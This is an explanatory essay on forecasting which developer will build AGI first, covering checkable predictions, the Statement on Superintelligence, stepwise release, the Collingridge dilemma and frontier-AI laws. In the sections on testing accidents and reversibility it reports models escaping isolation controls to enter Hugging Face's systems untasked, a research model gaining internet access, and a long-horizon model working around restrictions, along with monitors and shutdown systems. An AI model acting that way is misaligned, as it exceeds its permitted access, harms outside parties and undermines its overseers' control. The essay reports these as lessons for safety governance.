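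RAND rates trends in computing power and investment as the most reliable signals, and specific dates as among the least. This is mildly encouraging for forecasting which organisations could compete to build AGI.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast that AGI is near can affect its development by attracting money, staff and new laws. RAND compares this to Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chip company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with that pace. The industry's trade association used it as a baseline for planning. Such a forecast can be useful because it helps companies coordinate, but its success doesn't prove that the trend was inevitable.

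The expectation that Google would be first has already influenced the race by helping to create one of Google's main rivals. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others announced OpenAI that December.

A forecaster can in principle allow for this kind of effect. Suppose a company would have a 24% chance of being first if nobody published a forecast, and each percentage point in a widely read forecast adds 0.2 points to that chance by attracting staff and investors. A published forecast of 24% would be too low, because it would raise the chance to 24 + 0.2 × 24, or 28.8%. The correct forecast would be 30%, since 24 + 0.2 × 30 = 30. If each point instead lowered the chance by 0.2 points because the forecast spurred on the company's rivals, the correct forecast would be 20%.

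Nobody knows how much a forecast about AGI influences the outcome. The effect is probably tiny for a forecast by 98 people on Metaculus, and much larger for a prediction by the head of a company that is raising money. When a company head's prediction comes true, observers can't easily tell whether that person understood the race to build AGI or influenced it.

### How to repair a claim that nobody can check

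Undefined claims are the easiest to fix. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes predictions and grades them a year later. According to State of AI Report (2026), each prediction needs a named event, a threshold and a deadline. Yet one of the nine forecasts in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027," with no definition or threshold beside it.

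Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, forecasts the opposite in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, writing that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027. At the end of 2027, both sides could claim to have been right, since people already disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Written criteria for what counts as AGI would settle the matter, but the chosen definition can turn a forecast into a claim that the forecaster never meant to make.

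Even a more detailed forecast can leave too much room for interpretation. In 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. It later counted the prediction as correct because the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached first place on a web development leaderboard in July 2026, though it noted that this was not an overall lead. A reader who took the prediction to mean the overall lead would have counted it as wrong.

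Other claims are clear enough, but nobody can check them until it is too late. One example is the claim that a model is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended. As a reader commented on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, nobody can grade that claim until something goes wrong. The claim that the first AGI will keep the goals of the product it came from has the same problem. A better definition wouldn't let anyone check these claims sooner, but predicting earlier milestones might.

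*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, shows how milestones can make speculation easier to check. It begins with events in 2025, so its writers could check the early part long before the more dramatic later events were due. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that growth in computing power was mostly on pace with the scenario, with the possible exception of the largest training run, and that the speed-up of AI research was behind. Even this check was partly guesswork, because companies reveal little about the computing power they use for training.

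A milestone is informative only if one view makes it more likely than another does. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to the claim that the first AGI will come from a system that runs its own AI research. The State of AI Report predicts for 2027 that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led research on models, given equal time and computing power. Suppose this is 60% likely if the forecaster's claim is true and 20% likely if it is false. If it happens, the probability of the claim rises to:

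(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.43

If the milestone doesn't happen, the probability falls to 11%. If it were 60% likely either way, the forecaster should stay at 20%.

Deadlines can also make a good prediction look bad. In 2021 the State of AI Report predicted that Anthropic would become a third pole of AGI research within a year. The next report graded this as a miss, commenting "Not yet". Anthropic is now one of the three favourites on Metaculus, so the prediction named the right company but set too early a date. State of AI Report finds that its misses have more often been about timing than direction, but that it has sometimes picked the right trend and the wrong company, a mistake that would ruin a forecast of where AGI will first arise.

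Some claims cannot be tested at all. No observation can count against the claim that AGI already exists in secret and leaves no trace, and defining AGI or looking for milestones doesn't change that. If the words "leaves no trace" were removed, investigators could look for leaks or unexplained electricity use, but they would be checking a different claim.

Claims about what might have been can't be checked either, though conditional predictions can sometimes test part of them. Nobody can rerun history to find out whether DeepMind would have built AGI by now if it had stayed independent. A forecaster could instead predict that if a large company buys an independent AI developer in 2027, the developer's best model will rank lower on Epoch AI's capabilities index two years later than at the time of the sale. Several such cases would provide evidence about whether being bought holds developers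 back, but they wouldn't prove what would have happened to DeepMind.

Conditional forecasts are also more useful to people making decisions. RAND points out that officials who know an event has a 20% chance of happening still don't know whether anything they do would change that chance. With a forecast for each of the two policies they are considering, they could compare the chances. But officials will see the results of only the policy they choose, so the other forecast will go untested.

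### One vague claim made checkable

"AGI will grow out of coding tools" sounds like a forecast, but it has no deadline and doesn't define AGI or "grow out of". A forecaster could replace it with three claims that people can check:

1. The first system to match the median adult in all ten of Google DeepMind's faculties, in a test by people outside the company that built it, will be a model that the company already sells to programmers, or a direct successor to one. The forecast lapses if no system has passed by the end of 2035.
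2. On December 31, 2027, the model with the highest score on Epoch AI's capabilities index will also rank first or second on Arena's leaderboard for web development.
3. If OpenAI announces by March 31, 2028, that it has built an automated AI researcher, it will offer the same underlying model in a coding product within a year.

The claim about the ten faculties is closest to the original, but it could take nine years to settle, and somebody would have to organise the test. The claim about the leaderboards will be settled soon, but it is weaker evidence, because a very capable model might lead both lists even if coding played no part in its development. The claim about OpenAI tests whether AI research and paid coding continue to rely on the same systems, but only if the company meets its target.

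A forecaster can give each claim a probability and score it separately. If someone likes the original claim but wouldn't bet on any of these replacements, and can't write a fourth that they would bet on, the original probably predicted very little.

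## Whether forecasts are needed before AGI is built

Developers are already trying to build AGI, though nobody can forecast with much confidence which of them will be first or what people will eventually do with it. Some people think developers should wait until they know more. Tens of thousands have signed a call to prohibit the most powerful systems until scientists agree they will be safe. OpenAI has long argued that people learn what AI is good for, and what can go wrong with it, by building it and releasing it in steps. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in 1980 that people can manage with very little foresight as long as they can still reverse their decisions.

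### Agreement on safety first

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that this "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The institute describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

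The statement has 71,390 signatures. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. In the institute's own polling, 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo, according to Zvi's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

Neither condition concerns what people would use superintelligence for or who would build it first, which makes the demand more reasonable than it might sound. If Popper and Rosenberg are roughly right, nobody could produce a full list of the uses of a new general technology, so requiring one would amount to a permanent ban. Agreement on safety doesn't require such a list, just as an engineer can certify a bridge for 40-tonne lorries without knowing what they will carry.

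But the word "will" makes the first condition harder to meet. Suppose researchers found a reliable way to control a superintelligence, but it doubled the cost of training. They could then agree that somebody *can* build one safely, but to agree that somebody *will*, they would have to judge whether the leading developers were willing to pay double. That depends on who the developers are. Most respondents to the AGI-09 survey thought the builder's identity would matter, though they disagreed about which kind of developer was the most dangerous. A law that made every developer use the safe method would remove most of the need to guess.

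It is also unclear where the evidence for a consensus would come from. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. If some dangerous behaviour appears only in very capable systems, scientists may never agree about superintelligence without studying something close to it. The signatories can reply that existing models already give researchers plenty to study, and that the prohibition would not apply to those models. In its press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute expects AI tools to help solve some of the world's most pressing problems. This is a good reply for now, but it becomes weaker if the remaining questions are about behaviour that existing models don't show.

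The statement also leaves open who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus and how governments would enforce the prohibition. The institute describes the statement's purpose more modestly, as making it common knowledge that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence.

A developer could build AGI without breaking the prohibition, because matching people is a lower standard than outperforming all of them. But if Good's feedback loop works, the developer could then use the AGI to reach superintelligence fairly quickly, and might not know exactly when it had. To make the prohibition work, a government would therefore have to start restricting developers before they reached superintelligence, perhaps around the time of the first AGI.

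### Finding out by releasing in steps

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for months because it feared misuse. It later came to believe that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, as it explains in *How we think about safety and alignment*.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) argued that it was very difficult to plan "in a vacuum" because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far. It argued that a series of gradually stronger systems would give people and governments time to see what was happening, adapt the economy and write rules. Developers would also face fewer situations in which they had only one chance to get something right.

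OpenAI had some experience to support this. When it began selling access to GPT-3, it prepared for misuse such as misleading political content. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies, which had been less prominent in its early assessments.

Developers have discovered good uses in the same way. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) that GPT-3, a general-purpose model, could write simple programs from short descriptions, although nobody had trained it specifically to do so. They then trained a model for programming, and coding now seems the use most likely to lead to the first AGI. OpenAI had to build GPT-3 to discover this ability, but it didn't have to release the model.

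Critics of stepwise release object that OpenAI hasn't followed its own argument. A developer who took it literally would release a system, wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could, and then release a stronger one. OpenAI released GPT-4 only three and a half months after ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft launched a chatbot in between. By comparison, American factories took about 40 years to adapt to the dynamo. OpenAI did say in 2023 that it might change its plans significantly if the dangers of release outweighed the benefits, and that the most advanced developers might one day have to agree to limit how fast they increased their training compute. The argument is therefore compatible with much longer waits between releases, but a company that waits alone risks falling behind its rivals.

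OpenAI now starts its safety steps before it releases a model. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides the company's handling of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. In the research stage, OpenAI trains the model without an internet connection because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Staff then use the model for real work, giving it access to the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI says this changes the danger considerably, and it uses what it learns to decide whether to release the model. For public release, outside testers check the most capable models, and investigators look for misuse afterwards.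 If the evidence of safety falls short at any stage, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

If OpenAI builds the first AGI and keeps to this procedure, its own staff will be the first to use it for ordinary work. Much of their work is programming and AI research, so the procedure supports the forecast that one of these will be the first important use.

### Accidents during testing

Learning from release works best if a model can do little harm before its release. Several incidents in 2026 showed that this is no longer safe to assume. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta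 also disclosed that models had reached real organisations during tests.

日本時事新聞 reports that the main model in the July incident was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so even a decision never to release it could not have prevented the incident. OpenAI concluded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

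The incidents also affect what a forecaster should count as AGI's first use. A developer will test an AGI before anyone sells it or uses it for research. If the test includes trying to break into computers, AGI's first use may be a simulated attack, and a fault in the simulation could make that attack real.

OpenAI had foreseen this general kind of danger. Its *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reached its highest level of dangerous capability, regardless of release plans. But OpenAI did not conclude until August 7 that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, about a month after a different model had entered Hugging Face's systems. The rule was suitable, but OpenAI underestimated what its models could do at the time. A better forecast of capability might have helped, but forecasting which company would reach AGI first would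 have made no difference.

Defenders of stepwise learning can point out that OpenAI did learn from the incident. In an interview for Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman called the incident the company's biggest single wake-up call. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and extended its monitoring. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company had also moved resources towards safety.

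Trying a model out on a small scale before release has also worked better elsewhere. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI describes giving some staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model sometimes worked around restrictions in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI withdrew it, turned the failures into new tests, trained it to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions instead of single ones. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do.

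The two cases differ in who bore the risk. OpenAI's staff knew they were trying out an experimental model, and most of what it could damage belonged to their employer. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test. A developer can learn from mistakes that harm outsiders too, but the outsiders have a good claim to be asked first, or at least to expect strong evidence that the test will stay contained.

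OpenAI now accepts part of this. Altman told Fortune that the company should not train or release a model without a credible safety case, an evidence-based argument that people can control and monitor the model and that it will do what they intend. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It treats a full safety case as a goal, because new abilities can emerge unexpectedly as models improve.

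This brings OpenAI closer to the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence, since both want evidence of safety before a developer goes ahead. They still disagree about how much evidence is enough and who should judge it. OpenAI would assess one training run at a time, mostly by itself, while the signatories want scientific consensus and public support.

### Keeping decisions reversible

*The Social Control of Technology* (Collingridge, 1980) described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they can't yet see what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology has become so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

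His example of the first half is the motor car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. Leaded petrol illustrates the other half. Once engine makers had designed engines for it and refiners had built plants to produce it, removing the lead meant changing both the engines and the plants.

Collingridge thought that people's forecasts would usually fail, so they should choose options they could correct later, watch for signs of error, and limit the consequences of being wrong, rather than try harder to forecast. For example, a planner might prefer many small power stations to one huge one, even at a slightly higher price, because the planner can stop after building only some of them.

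AI developers have some choices between options that are easier and harder to reverse. OpenAI could quickly withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update because the model ran on its own computers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do the same, because others may have kept copies. In 2023 OpenAI listed both selling access and publishing models as ways to promote the use of AI. On Collingridge's reasoning, a developer should be much more reluctant to publish an AGI than to sell access to one, even if it expects the same benefits from both.

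OpenAI's new shutdown system follows the same principle. On September 20, 2026, a research model gained limited internet access. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. A central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But most of the September delay came after a person had started checking, so a faster switch would have helped only if someone had decided sooner to use it. That job was also only research. With so many people using ChatGPT and businesses reorganising around AI agents, a company that found a serious fault in a widely used AGI might hesitate much longer.

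Shared limits could be easier to relax than to tighten. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman propose that developers agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Developers lose some time if the first limit is too strict, but governments may have to take away a system that millions of people already depend on if it is too loose. Collingridge would probably have favored starting with a strict limit. However, Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI hasn't proposed where to set the first limit, who would check it, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

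Collingridge's remedy still requires some foresight, because somebody has to recognise which mistakes will be irreversible. Most people would include a model escaping its developer's control, the theft of its weights and an engineered disease. Planners can prepare for these scenarios without agreeing on how likely they are. If the product that an AGI grows out of shapes its goals, knowing the product would help testers choose what to look for. But they can test for flattery and deception without knowing whether the product will be a coding tool or a companion.

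### What the law requires developers to foresee

Three sets of rules now require developers of powerful models to use some foresight. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires the most. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm.

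Signatories agree to identify the large-scale risks of each such model and to write scenarios of how each risk could arise. They must model those risks and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They also report past and expected uses of the model, including its use in developing and evaluating other models. This reporting requirement covers the case in which a company first uses AGI for AI research.

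The code also requires signatories to forecast capabilities. They divide each risk into levels and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of their models has already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but they must explain their assumptions and how uncertain they are. They may use forecasts and surveys they have produced with other developers.

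California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less forecasting. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish the model's intended uses. The largest developers must also publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover the developer's own use of its models as well as their public release. This is useful because the law doesn't depend on guessing whether the first dangerous use will happen before or after release.

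New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so a developer that complies with one will have done most of the work needed to comply with the other.

| | Expected or intended uses | Risk scenarios | Forecasts of capability | Who will be first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the developer's own models | No |
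| California's SB 53 | Yes, at release | No, but the law lists kinds of catastrophe to assess | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, at release | No, but it lists similar kinds of harm | No | No |

None of these rules requires a forecast of who will build AGI first. They apply to every developer above a certain size, which lawmakers measure mainly by the computation used in training and, in the two American states, also by revenue. OpenAI (2026) addresses both California's law and the EU code in one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and what that document has to cover would not change if another developer took the lead.

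The EU's AI Office sees the signatories' frameworks in full, but comparing their estimates would not reliably show which company is ahead. Each company defines its own levels of risk, Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and a company that expects stricter supervision has a reason to give a late date. The estimates would be more useful for deciding how soon the office needs to hire people who can test the next generation of models.

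Lawmakers have relied partly on foresight and partly on experience. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI argues that governments should continue this way, agreeing on safeguards now and strengthening them as they learn more. This is close to Collingridge's advice, if governments do revise the rules. The July incident happened in a test, only six months after California's law took effect, so it should prompt lawmakers to check whether the law's provisions on internal use are strong enough.

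### When it pays to know who will be first

Whether someone needs a forecast of who will build AGI first depends on the decision they have to make. The value of information is how much knowing a fact beforehand improves a decision on average, so it is zero if people would make the same choice whatever the fact turned out to be.

Take an example with invented numbers. A safety team can work at only one of two developers. Developer A has a 60% chance of building AGI first, and developer B has a 40% chance. The team averts 100 units of harm if it is at the developer that comes first, and 20 if it is at the other. Placing it at A averts, on average:

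0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68

Placing the team at B averts only 52 units, so a planner with no further information should choose A, which averts 68. A planner who knew which developer would be first would always avert 100. That knowledge therefore lets the team avert 32 more units, nearly half of what it can avert without it.

Now suppose the planner could instead pay for a measure that covers both developers, such as a shared testing standard, and averts 90 units whichever developer is first. Without a forecast, the planner should choose the measure. A planner who knew which developer would be first could do slightly better by sending the team there, but that knowledge is now worth only 10 units.

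Real forecasts are never certain, so suppose a forecaster picks the right developer 80% of the time, whichever developer that is. Following the forecast averts an average of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20, or 84 units, so the forecast is worth 16 units if the team is the only option. If the shared measure is also available, the forecast is worth nothing, because even when the forecaster picks A, A's chance of being first rises only to 86%. A team there would then avert about 89 units on average, which is less than the measure's 90.

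Collingridge's advice has a similar effect. Suppose the planner can move the team once the winner becomes clear, and a team that arrives late averts 70 units instead of 20. Starting at A then averts 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 70 = 88 units without any forecast.

| What the planner can do | No forecast | Forecast that is right 80% of the time | Certain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the team once | 68 | 84 | 100 |
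| Place the team, and move it late if necessary | 88 | 94 | 100 |
| Place the team once, or choose the shared measure | 90 | 90 | 100 |

A forecast helps most in the top row, where the planner has to commit to one developer and can't switch later. Even there, the developers may keep building while the planner waits for the forecast. An 80% forecast improves the result by 16 units, so the planner should not wait for it if the delay would worsen the result by more than that.

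The real race has more than two contenders, which makes betting on one of them worse. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave their favourite, Alphabet, a 33.1% chance of being first. With the same payoffs, a team placed at Alphabet would avert about 46 units on average, so a shared measure would be better if it averted more than that. Knowing for certain which contender would be first would be worth about 54 units, but nobody can provide that certainty.

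The example assumes that shared measures take effect, which favors them. If developers or governments might fail to agree on a measure, and it would then avert nothing, it needs at least a 76% chance of success to match the 68 units from placing the team at A. OpenAI's proposal for shared limits, which has no enforcer, may have a lower chance. In that case the planner again has to choose which developer to place the team at, and a forecast is valuable for that choice.

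Several organisations have already had to make the first kind of decision. In November 2026 OpenAI began *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which places assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company. METR staff had already worked inside Anthropic. An assessor working inside OpenAI this winter can't also work inside Google DeepMind, so these groups need a rough idea of which developers matter most. That idea doesn't have to be very good, because assessors can move later and METR has already worked at two of the three favourites. A government with enough security specialists to protect only one company's weights would face a harder choice, because it couldn't recover another company's weights after they were stolen.

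Decisions of the second kind include laws such as SB 53, rules that make every developer report serious accidents, and common standards for when to slow or stop development, which OpenAI has promised to support internationally. A prohibition on superintelligence would also qualify if governments could enforce it everywhere. People can write any of these without knowing who is ahead, although politicians who think their own country is ahead may be less willing to sign.

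In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a commitment that depends on a forecast of who will build AGI first. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger, according to the charter, would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years. The Metaculus forecast of June 2026 gave no company a better-than-even chance of being first at any date. If OpenAI's leaders relied on forecasts like that one, a rival might finish its AGI before they concluded that the promise applied.
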